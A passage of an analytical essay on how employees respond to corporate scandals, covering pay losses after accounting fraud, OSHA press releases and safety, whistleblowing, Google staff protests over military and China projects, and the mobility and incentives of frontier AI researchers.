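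Choi and Gipper found larger losses where few local employers were in the same industry. Staff of fraud firms there earned at least 13% less than staff of matched firms in almost every year, compared with 6% to 9% less after the fraud in places with many such employers. The contrast may be weaker than this suggests, because fraud firms in places with many such employers had been paying 6% to 8% more than their matches shortly before the fraud. Measured from that starting point, their staff lost roughly as much as staff in places with few such employers.

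Lower-paid employees also lose more, according to the published paper, although they are the least likely to have been involved in the fraud. In the draft, the best-paid tenth had no clear loss, while everyone else earned about 8% to 13% less after the fraud. Choi told Walsh that skilled, well-paid workers are more mobile. Autor and colleagues found the same pattern with competition from Chinese imports. High earners lost little when they changed employers, while low earners tended to move to other manufacturers, where imports hurt them again.

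The explanation is plausible, but the draft's evidence for it is fragile. When Choi and Gipper removed their adjustment for local shocks, the best-paid tenth lost an average of 16.4% a year, more than the 13% for all staff in the equivalent comparison. They suspect that the adjustment removes too much, because a county may have very few top earners in any one industry. The "lower-paid" group is also nine-tenths of the workforce, so it includes many engineers and accountants as well as warehouse staff.

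### Does stigma reach ordinary employees?

Career stigma could account for some of the loss. Groysberg and his co-authors found a penalty of nearly 4% for executives who had left before the misconduct began. His co-author Serafeim would not tell Money magazine whether the effects extended beyond finance. According to the magazine, two years after Enron's bankruptcy, former employees told the *New York Times* that the company had become "a scarlet letter on their resumes".

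Choi and Gipper tested for stigma among ordinary staff by looking at people who left in the first year of a fraud, before it became public. These people left too early to lose their jobs in the later layoffs, but they still earned less after the fraud ended than people who had left the comparison firms at the same time.

Stigma is only one possible reason these workers earned less. Where a fraud lasted long enough, the early leavers were already earning less before anyone outside knew, so some of them may have moved to worse jobs. When Choi and Gipper compared them with all employees of the comparison firms, rather than only those who left, their pay recovered after the fraud. Stigma also seems to hurt senior people most, whereas the losses after fraud were clearest outside the top tenth. Layoffs into a crowded job market probably explain more of the losses than stigma does.

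### Charging for a risk that workers can see

Workers ask for higher pay when they have reason to doubt a firm's accounts. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed soon after Enron did. Andersen's other clients then corrected their accounts more often, and Stanford GSB reports that their employees began to worry about layoffs and demanded higher wages. *Financial Reporting Quality and Wage Differentials* (Choi, Gipper and Malik, 2023) found a similar premium at firms with poor financial reporting. One of its tests used changes in pay when workers moved between firms.

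These employees were asking for compensation for the risk to their jobs, and may have had no moral objection. The amounts can be large. Graham and colleagues estimate that when a firm's credit rating drops from AA to BBB, the extra pay its workers require for the risk of bankruptcy is worth about 2.3% of the firm's value.

A firm that hides its problems avoids paying workers extra for the risk until those problems are exposed. Choi and Gipper suggest that some executives may falsify accounts partly to delay staff demands for this extra pay. People who joined a firm in the first year of its fraud may have earned about 8% more than recruits at the comparison firms that year, though the evidence is weak, and they earned less in later years. They don't seem to have received lasting compensation for a risk they didn't know about.

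### Why pay can rise at the firm and fall for its workers

The Glassdoor and Census results are partly compatible because Glassdoor salaries measure pay at a firm, while the Census data follow workers even after they leave. For example, a company could give its remaining engineers a 3% raise while the people it dismissed earned 10% less elsewhere. Zhou and Makridis, who also used Glassdoor salaries, found no lasting change in average pay at firms after accounting fraud, while Choi and Gipper found large losses for people who had worked at such firms.

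That can't be the whole explanation, because people who stayed at the fraud firms also earned between 6.5% and 11% less in the later years than people who stayed at the comparison firms. The fraud firms evidently did not pay a premium to keep their workers.

The type of scandal probably matters more. *Firm Reputation and the Labor Market* left out accounting fraud, and most of the firms it studied needed roughly the same staff after the scandal as before. Such a firm may have to pay more to fill its jobs. A firm caught in accounting fraud usually turns out to earn less than it claimed and to employ more people than it needs, and a firm that is cutting jobs has little reason to raise wages.

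Bankruptcy makes workers' losses worse, but staff of fraud firms that avoided bankruptcy still earned 6% to 12% less a year. These staff made up most of the sample.

Skill affects how workers fare in both kinds of scandal. People with advanced degrees appear to have received nearly all of the pay premium in the Glassdoor data, and the best-paid tenth of workers may have escaped most of the losses after fraud. An employee with several other offers can ask for a raise if the firm survives and leave if it doesn't. Most other workers seem to get no raise after a scandal and, in the worst cases, to earn less for a long time.

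### The bill for an ordinary firm

A hypothetical company has 10,000 employees, a payroll of $1 billion and normal turnover of 15% a year, so the average salary is $100,000 and 1,500 people normally leave each year. A scandal damages its reputation but not its sales, and a regulator fines it 5% of revenue. If revenue is four times the payroll, or $4 billion, the fine is $200 million.

An estimate of the talent cost rests on these assumptions:

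- The Glassdoor premium applies to the whole payroll, because it is an average over existing staff and recruits.
- Turnover rises by 3.93% of its normal level for one year, the effect that Tuck School of Business reports for a fine of this size. That means 59 extra leavers.
- Replacing a leaver costs one year's salary in the central case, half that in the low case and double in the high case.
- The lost work is a guess, since none of these studies measures it. In the central case, staff do 1% less work for a year.

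| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage premium | 1.4% for 1 year = $14m | 3.9%, then 2.2% for 1 year = $61m | 3.9%, then 2.2% for 3 years = $105m |
| Extra leavers | $3m | $6m | $12m |
| Lost work | none | 1% for 1 year = $10m | 2% for 1 year = $20m |
| Talent cost | $17m | $77m | $137m |
| Share of the $200m fine | 9% | 39% | 69% |

In the central case, the company's workers cost it about two-fifths as much as the regulator does. The wage premium makes up four-fifths of this talent cost, but its size is uncertain. If the true premium were zero, which the data don't rule out, the talent cost would be about $16 million.

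Whether the talent cost exceeds the fine depends heavily on how much of a company's revenue goes on wages. The central talent cost is 7.7% of payroll, so it exceeds a fine of 5% of revenue only where payroll is more than about 65% of revenue. Few companies outside businesses like consulting are likely to spend that much on wages. Most fines are smaller, though. If the premium depends on publicity and not on the size of the fine, a fine of 0.5% of revenue would cost this company $20 million, while its workers' reaction would cost about $72 million.

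The cost of a scandal also depends on the mix of staff, and could be much higher for an employer that relies entirely on highly educated people. If everyone at the company had an advanced degree and received the premium in the Glassdoor estimates, two years of extra pay would cost about $254 million, more than the larger fine. That figure is based on very few salary reports.

Now suppose the scandal is an accounting fraud, and all 10,000 employees joined before it began. If each loses half a year's pay on average, they lose $500 million in total, which is two and a half times the fine and more than six times the central talent cost. That figure excludes the savings lost by employees who own shares in the firm. *The Economic Consequences of Financial Misreporting* found that staff reduced their holdings after a firm restated its accounts, but by then the bad news was already out. The firm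 does not pay the $500 million, so executives who weigh only the firm's costs and gains have no reason to consider it when they decide whether to falsify the books.

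## Does pressure from workers change what firms do?

A firm can lose applicants, staff and money after a scandal without changing its conduct. Testing whether pressure from workers changes conduct is hard, because researchers need a record of it kept by someone outside the firm. They also need workers to be better informed or more powerful in some places than in others, for reasons unrelated to the conduct. Workplace safety comes closest to meeting both conditions, because government inspectors count the violations.

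### Fines in the local paper

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not announce the rule, so most employers could only have learned of it by reading about another employer's fine. Some regions already had such a rule. When OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 in April 2009, the local newspaper ran the story the same day.

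Johnson (2017), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used OSHA's cutoff for issuing press releases about fines as a natural experiment. A plant fined $41,000 is probably no more dangerous than one fined $39,000, but it is more likely to end up in the newspaper. At other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, inspectors later found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection around plants just above the cutoff than around those just below it. OSHA's offices applied the rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points, so each release must have prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.45 ÷ 0.26), a reduction of about 73% from the usual 2.4.

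The published version of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much improvement as one press release. The draft put the number at 40 or more, but it counted only neighbouring workplaces within five kilometres, and the improvement reached workplaces up to 50 kilometres away.

Johnson argues that employers were worried about how their workers would react. In counties where inspectors had often found a union on site, a press release cut violations by 3.9 per inspection. In other counties it made no clear difference. Johnson found almost the same contrast between states without right-to-work laws, which let workers benefit from a union contract without paying dues, and states with them. Workplaces with no union of their own improved too, perhaps because their managers wanted to keep unions out.

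These estimates are almost certainly too large. Workplaces averaged 2.4 violations, so a press release could not have removed 3.9 unless the strongly unionised areas had far more violations to begin with. The accident figures have a similar problem. Areas just above the cutoff had 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or a serious accident. If only about a quarter of those areas got an extra press release, each release would have had to prevent more accidents than would have happened without it.

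The difference between areas is more believable than the size of the effect, but unions may not fully explain it. Right-to-work states often have other laws that favour employers. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2022), a set of slides, also reports larger effects where local newspapers were strong, and newspapers and unions may be strong in the same places.

If Johnson is right, the workers had power because they were organised, and they didn't need to be scarce specialists. But the violations endangered the workers themselves, who might not have pushed as hard over a practice that hurt only customers.

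### Do exposed firms reoffend less?

Johnson's main result concerns neighbouring workplaces that had not been exposed, and the evidence on the exposed workplaces is weak. An early draft, Johnson (2014), in *Public Safety Announcements*, found fewer later violations at the exposed workplaces, but most of the estimates could have been due to chance. The 2017 draft found a clearer drop after adding earlier cases from two regions and leaving out construction, where a contractor's next inspection may be at a different site. Johnson still called the result only suggestive because the sample was small.

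Even a solid drop wouldn't show that workers caused it. Johnson compared strongly and weakly unionised areas only for the neighbouring plants, so customers or embarrassed owners could have caused the change at the exposed plants.

No study appears to show that firms reoffend less because of how their workers reacted. DesJardine and Briscoe measured who left after a violation, and Choi and Gipper measured what happened to pay, but neither tested whether the firms reoffended. A researcher could follow fined firms for some years and check whether those that lost more staff committed fewer violations. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because losing experienced staff can itself cause violations.

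### A first review on Glassdoor

Workers can learn about employers from reviews on Glassdoor without a regulator's help. *The Disciplinary Effect of Social Media* (Dube and Zhu, 2021) used a difference-in-differences design to compare companies that received their first reviews at different times. After a company's first reviews appeared, its corporate social responsibility ratings for employee relations and diversity improved. Dube and Zhu attribute this to companies wanting to remain competitive as employers. According to Fordham University, where Dube teaches, the study looked at up to the first ten reviews of more than 2,700 companies, and only companies with negative early reviews took action.

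One would expect that pattern if bad reviews made hiring harder. But some of the badly reviewed companies may have had problems that would have ended anyway. A company might also raise its score by adopting a policy that changes little in practice.

The scores measure only how a company treats its staff. A bank with bad reviews for long hours could cut the hours and keep selling customers unsuitable mortgages. Its happier staff might even be less likely to object to those sales.

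### Making it safer to complain

Workers often know about misconduct before anyone outside does, but most keep quiet. Weil, Costa and Schneider surveyed American shop and restaurant workers and found that 38% had experienced a violation, most often over pay. Of those workers, only 26.5% complained, usually to a manager, and 1.4% went to a government agency. About five in every 1,000 workers surveyed therefore reported a violation to an agency that could fine their employer.

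The researchers attribute this silence to fear of retaliation and link unions to an eightfold increase in complaints to the government. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) adds that many employees don't know how to report misconduct or doubt that the regulator will investigate.

If fear keeps workers quiet, they should speak up more when losing a job costs them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using large increases in American unemployment benefits. When benefits rose, workers filed more safety complaints. Violations and penalties also rose, so the extra complaints don't seem to have been mostly frivolous. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. Better alternatives to their current job can therefore make workers more willing to complain as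 well as to quit.

But a rise in recorded violations shows only that inspectors caught more, which doesn't mean firms behaved better. The evidence on behaviour comes from a change in the law. Most American employers can dismiss people for almost any reason, but many states came to forbid firing someone for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) finds that injuries fell substantially as a result, and attributes 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to the change. An earlier version (2022) reports that protections in statutes helped only if employers faced strong penalties for ignoring them. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* concludes that safety gets worse when something deters workers from complaining.

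In all of these studies, the people who complain are also the people at risk. The closest evidence on harm to outsiders concerns fraud against the US government. The False Claims Act lets a whistleblower sue a firm on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that when appeals courts made the rewards more generous, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits and the government joined a larger share of them. So some insiders will report fraud against taxpayers, at least when they can be paid for it. But these results are about lawsuits, and they don't show whether firms then cheated the government less.

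### When employee activists succeed

Employees can also campaign against conduct that is legal. In *Social Activism in and around Organizations* (2016), a review of research on such campaigns, Forrest Briscoe and Abhinav Gupta distinguish employees from outside activists. Employees know how the company makes decisions and whom they need to persuade, but they depend on it for pay and promotion, which makes disruptive tactics risky. Outsiders can use such tactics more freely, but they know less about the company and have less access to its managers.

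Sympathetic leaders help workers organize. Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick found in 2014 that gay and lesbian employees of large American companies were more likely to form a staff group under a politically liberal chief executive. One company's concession can also influence others. In *The Nixon-in-China Effect* (2008), Briscoe and Safford found that companies were more likely to offer health benefits to employees' same-sex partners after a company known for resisting activists gave in.

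These campaigns were about how a company treats its own staff. Meeting such demands may cost the company little, but giving up a customer or a market costs more.

### Four protests at Google

Google's employees have demanded that the company reverse particular decisions and that it change its rules. Reversing a decision settles one case, while a rule change is supposed to bind the company in later cases as well. Google can also withdraw a concession years after making it.

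| Protest | Decision reversed | Rule changed | Concession later withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Yes, Google let the contract expire | Yes, a pledge not to build AI for weapons | Yes, the pledge went in 2025 |
| Dragonfly, 2018 | Yes, Google ended the project | No | No |
| Walkout, 2018 | No | Yes, Google ended forced arbitration | No |
| Project Nimbus, 2024 | No | No | Nothing to withdraw |

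Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018 Google employees sent their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter asking him to cancel the company's contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About 4,000 eventually signed it, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the next year. It also published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but allowed other military work.

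The protest clearly affected Google, but it probably made little difference to people in places where the drones flew, because the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Similarly, the computer players in Schneider and colleagues' second experiment took every job that people refused. The contract was also small. Google told staff it was worth $9 million, although leaked emails showed that executives hoped for far more later.

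Dragonfly was a censored search engine that Google was developing for China. After the press revealed it in August 2018, about 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more openness and a say in ethical reviews. In November, several hundred signed a public call to cancel the project. Google told the US Senate in July 2019 that it had terminated Dragonfly, and it has not launched such a search engine since.

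Employees were only partly responsible for this. American politicians of both parties, including the vice-president, had also attacked the project. According to press reports, the most damaging internal objection came from Google's privacy staff, who discovered that the project was using data they had not reviewed. Google then cut off the project's access to the data. Because reviewing the use of data was part of their job, the privacy staff could obstruct the project without organising a protest.

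The walkout on 1 November 2018 was much larger, with 20,000 employees and contractors taking part, by the organisers' count. It followed a *New York Times* report that Google had paid a senior executive, Andy Rubin, $90 million when he left after an accusation of sexual misconduct, which he denied. The workers' demands included an end to forced arbitration (a contract term that keeps disputes out of court), a public report on harassment, equal pay, and a seat for an employee on the board.

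Within a week Google made arbitration optional for claims of sexual harassment and assault, and in 2019 it extended this to all employee disputes with the company. It did not give employees a board seat. The arbitration concession has lasted, and since 2022 a federal law has stopped any American employer from forcing harassment claims into arbitration.

Google and Amazon share a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Employees had objected to it since 2021. In April 2024 some of them held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to demand that the company drop the contract. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all. Some of those dismissed said they had only been watching. Google kept the contract. Half of Nimbus would be worth more than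 60 times the $9 million that Google quoted for Maven. Israeli officials had also said that the terms prevented the companies from cutting off service because of a boycott.

A few dozen people occupying offices also put less pressure on a company than thousands of signatures do, and the occupation gave Google an easier reason to fire them. So the different outcomes could reflect the size of the contract, the number of protesters, their tactics or the job market, and four cases are too few to tell which of these mattered.

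### The weapons pledge disappears

Google abandoned the pledge that followed Maven in less than seven years, removing it from its public website in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), an account of BBC interviews, reports that under the contract the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used the models.

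More than 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, about 0.3% of the around 190,000 people Google's parent company employed at the end of 2025. About 4,000 had signed the Maven letter, nearly 5% of the company's workforce of around 85,000 at the time.

Some employees tried to persuade the leadership privately. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes lobbying the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, over lunch and messaging the chief executive. Turner also wrote a set of limits and oversight rules for government contracts, which by his account nobody evaluated. Google signed the deal, and he left. A Google director also left over the contracts in June, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). In October a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, resigned over Google's work for the American and Israeli militaries. She had used sick leave and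 holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, she said in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). By Hirschman's argument, Google will now hear fewer objections, because these people cared enough to object and have left.

The pledge was easier to withdraw than the other concessions because Google could delete it from a website. To revive Dragonfly, Google would have to build a product in full public view, and federal law now prevents it from bringing back forced arbitration for harassment. Keeping the pledge also became riskier as military demand for AI grew. Nolan reports that Anthropic, the only leading AI company to refuse the Pentagon's terms, was then labelled a "supply chain risk", and that the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Google's managers had to weigh the anger of 600 employees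 against the risk of similar treatment.

### Layoffs, gag clauses and a union

One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had always meant "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that the company would drop them. Current and former employees said that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened that leverage. In the wage model, their outside options had worsened, so managers had less reason to believe they would leave.

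Employees also seem to have become more worried about their own jobs. In July 2026 more than 4,500 signed a petition asking Google for better protection in layoffs, including a chance to leave voluntarily before the company dismisses anyone, according to TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026). Over seven times as many people signed it as signed the letter about the Pentagon. The comparison is rough, because different people organised the two campaigns and employees might find it riskier to criticise a military contract. But it fits the evidence from safety complaints and Glassdoor, where workers pressed for changes that benefited them directly.

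Fear of retaliation discourages workers from speaking up even when the job market is good. Two organisers of the 2018 walkout said that Google had punished them by changing their jobs, which Google denied, and both left within a year. Liguori spoke to the BBC even though, she said, her contract in principle forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. She said colleagues were afraid of damaging their careers. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports growing frustration at DeepMind's London office over legally binding limits on what staff may say. Google told the BBC that employees have safe ways to raise concerns and that its policies prohibit retaliation.

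DeepMind employees in London have responded by trying to form a union. They want Google to restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. In May 2026, 98% of voters backed the plan in a ballot limited to the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through a public mediator, as Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports.

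The talks did not satisfy the employees. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles such disputes, to trigger a formal ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that organisers hoped more than half of about 1,200 eligible employees would vote. If just over half voted, about 300 votes would win.

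If the union won statutory recognition, British law would require Google to bargain with it over pay, hours and holiday, but not over the weapons pledge or the right to refuse a project, which the workers also want. To win those, the union would have to make it damaging for Google to say no, as the Maven protesters did in 2018.

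## How scarce and mobile AI researchers are, and what ties them down

Few employers seem as vulnerable as frontier AI developers to employees quitting and job seekers staying away over a scandal. These developers pay specialists enormous sums, and their rivals are usually hiring. A scandal does them serious harm only if the people they lose are hard to replace, and researchers who object to their employer's conduct are unlikely to leave if they would have to give up too much.

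### Many experts, few with the right experience

AI researchers in general are not especially scarce. *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2026, traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most prestigious in the field. About 34% of those traced worked in the United States. If the sample is representative, some 8,700 authors at this one conference worked there.

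Most of these authors have probably never helped to train a frontier model. People can learn that job only at the few companies that do it, so universities can't quickly produce more people with this experience. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes this group as relatively small. American companies also have a smaller share of the wider field to recruit from than before. In 2022, 46% of NeurIPS authors worked in the United States and 27% in China, but by 2025 China was ahead, with 41%. More Chinese graduates now stay in China, which the Carnegie Endowment attributes to the country's booming AI industry and tighter American visa rules.

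Pay is a more direct sign of scarcity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026 (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is $106,920 per person per month, or about $1.3 million a year. The average covers all 5,300 employees, including lawyers and sales staff, and $1.1 billion of the total was stock (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*). The average therefore depends on the value of Anthropic's shares as well as on what rivals were offering.

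High pay doesn't always make people more likely to leave. In the wage model, Ines left her insurer because it paid her only slightly more than the least she would accept. A researcher who earns a million dollars more than anyone else would pay her might stay even if a scandal bothers her a lot. People are most likely to leave when they have a rival offer close to their current pay, and companies bid against each other mainly for the best-known researchers.

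### Who counts the moves

The most recent figures on mobility come from Zeki Data, a British company that collects information on technical workers. In August 2026 it used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, leaving out managers and executives. Nolan reports the ratio of hires to departures at four of the companies.

For three of them she also gives the yearly growth in research and engineering staff, which makes it possible to estimate how many people left:

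departures as a share of starting staff = growth ÷ (hires per departure − 1)

OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one it lost, and its research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year. Annual departures therefore equaled roughly 21% of the staff it had at the start of the year.

| Company | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in staff | Implied departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 7% |
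| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 21% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not given | unknown |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | up to about 27% |

The growth figures are averages over several years, so the last column is rough. The estimate for DeepMind is probably too high because it combines recent hiring with growth from better years.

Hires per departure is a poor measure of loyalty. A company that has stopped growing hires one person for each who leaves, however content its staff are. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2, and slower growth alone could explain much of that fall. The figure of 12 may also be inflated, because Google merged its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, into DeepMind in April 2023, and Zeki may have counted those researchers as new hires.

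Older figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, suggest a similar order. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports two-year retention of 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If those rates describe people two years after they joined, about 11% of Anthropic's recruits and 18% of OpenAI's left each year. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) finds that about 9% of engineers at twelve large technology companies leave each year. Recent recruits usually leave more often than long-serving staff, so people at Anthropic and DeepMind may be no more likely to leave than other engineers with similar tenure.

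SignalFire also found in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse. For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. If these ratios compare the numbers of people who moved, they partly reflect the sizes of the companies. Suppose a small company has 500 engineers and 500 vacancies, a large one has 2,000 engineers and 400 vacancies, and the rest of the industry has 1,000 vacancies. If each of the two companies loses 10% of its engineers, and they choose at random among the vacancies elsewhere, about 67 people would move from the large company to the small one and 14 the other way. That is a ratio of nearly 5 to 1, even though nobody prefers either company.

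Both sources also have a commercial interest in the subject. Zeki's business is talent data, and it gave its analysis to *Fortune* exclusively. SignalFire uses its own platform, which it says tracks more than 650 million people, to spot talent and help the companies it invests in hire. A dramatic talent war is good advertising for both firms, which gives them a reason to publish the most striking ratios, though not to invent the job moves behind them. Public profiles can also be out of date or vague. SignalFire left Meta's AI division out of its 2026 analysis of AI companies because LinkedIn doesn't list it separately.

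### Why people change companies

Neither firm's figures show why anyone moved. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, top researchers care about pay, but also about computing power, influence over what the company builds and freedom to pursue their own technical ideas. Some want shares in a company about to go public. Researchers also follow each other, and Zeki's founder told Nolan that people who leave DeepMind to start companies bring some of their friends.

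DeepMind is a useful test because its employees had a clear moral reason to leave. Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025 and signed the Pentagon deal in April 2026, and at least a few people resigned over the company's military work. But DeepMind's ratio had been falling since 2023. Three current and two former employees gave Nolan other explanations for the recent departures, including cash-heavy offers from rivals, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the chance to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Some researchers disliked the shift from open-ended science to Google's products. DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing research, delaying some papers by six months.

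The leavers' destinations don't clearly show a moral motive either. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms, while 21% went to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, which had not. Anthropic was also growing much faster than its rivals, so it may have drawn a quarter of the leavers simply because it had that share of the available jobs. But most of that year came before the Pentagon deal, so these figures can't rule out a moral reaction afterward.

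DeepMind's losses are also smaller than they appear. Zeki describes a net loss of specialists in large language models and related systems, because they made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, then for every 100 departures it would have lost about 19 of these specialists and hired about 31. Their number probably grew, even though their share of the staff may have shrunk. The newcomers may still have been less experienced than the people they replaced.

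Researchers also leave startups for established companies. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab and raised about $2 billion for it, but in January 2026 three members of its founding team went back to OpenAI. One former OpenAI researcher said the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise" (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). Established companies could offer more cash, more computing power and shares that employees might be able to sell sooner. Some staff had also been frustrated by Thinking Machines' lack of clear product plans.

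Public criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety evidently didn't stop them from returning. But there is no sign that they had left over its conduct, so we can learn little from their return about people who did.

Anthropic's popularity is equally hard to interpret. Its emphasis on safety seems to have attracted some engineers, but so did its coding models and the prospect of a stock market listing. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried that new people were coming for the money rather than the mission. The listing in November 2026 has made the role of reputation easier to test, because new recruits can no longer hope to profit from it. If the shares do badly and Anthropic still attracts people from better-paying rivals, its reputation would be a more convincing explanation.

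### Harder to leave the industry than the company

Companies usually grant employees shares that vest over several years, and employees who leave lose the shares that haven't vested. This does more to keep researchers in the industry than at one company. If a researcher would lose $3 million in shares by leaving, a rival can offer her $3 million to replace them. A university or charity probably can't, and nobody will compensate her if she resigns to criticise the industry.

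Her employer can also raise its own offer. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly offered some researchers bonuses of more than $2 million, and extra shares worth $20 million or more, to stop them joining a company founded by its former chief scientist. Large offers don't always keep researchers. Kabir mentions one who left Meta after a year despite having been recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. According to Kahn and Goldman, Google and Meta have granted shares that vest quickly, sometimes within months. Quick vesting helps with recruitment, but it leaves employees with less to lose by going.

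Employees of a private company can find it hard to sell even the shares they have earned, because they usually have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. Anthropic's listing changed this for its staff. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), directors, officers, and current and former employees and consultants, but not the founders, could together sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, worth about $26 billion at the offering price of $83. Most other shares are under a lock-up, a temporary ban on selling that ends in stages over the following year.

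A lock-up may encourage employees to keep quiet, because a scandal could lower the share price before they can sell. It doesn't force them to stay, since people who resign keep the shares they have already earned. After selling, some employees will be rich enough to resign without another job, or to speak publicly without worrying about their next salary. The listing could therefore lead more long-serving staff to become critics in 2027. Newer employees, whose shares are mostly unvested, will have less freedom.

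Non-compete agreements let people leave the industry but stop them from joining a rival. In 2025 DeepMind was reportedly barring some researchers from working for competitors for six to twelve months while it continued to pay them. California doesn't enforce non-competes against employees, so they matter mainly elsewhere, including in London, where DeepMind has its headquarters. A year away from the newest models is a long time in this field, and a rival may not want to wait. That weakens the threat that staff will take their experience to a competitor they find less objectionable.

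Immigration rules make quitting harder for some researchers. Among the authors in the Carnegie study, 57% had a first degree from China, and 31% of those worked abroad. If everyone in that 31% had gone to the United States, they would make up about half of the authors there, although many will have permanent residence or citizenship by now. A foreign worker on an H-1B visa, a common American visa for specialists, generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor after leaving a job. That limit is little trouble for someone with an offer from another AI company, but someone who resigns in protest before deciding what to do next could have to leave the country.

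Finally, some people stay because they think they do more good from inside the company. They may expect a less careful person to replace them, or a less careful company to overtake theirs. They could be right. Google's privacy staff were able to obstruct the Dragonfly project only because they worked there. But Hirschman warned that this belief can also be an excuse, and people earning a million dollars a year have a financial reason to use it. The belief is more credible from someone who can point to a decision they changed, or who has said in advance what would make them leave.

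### Protection for people who speak up

Researchers who stay can push for change from inside, and those at Anthropic have an unusual formal way to do it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares that gives employees a vote on a few matters but no share of the profits. The co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust can appoint a majority of the board. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. But that power would be of little use to employees in a dispute with the founders.

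An employee who fails to persuade managers may want to warn people outside the company. Ordinary American whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, but AI researchers often worry about dangers that break no law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law has to be tailored to the ways this industry can silence people, such as agreements that put a departing employee's shares at risk if they criticise the company.

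California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further than ordinary law by protecting certain employees of frontier AI developers who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

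However, the law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report suspected legal violations. Much of what the public would call a scandal, such as misleading users or breaking a promise about military work, also falls well short of a catastrophe.

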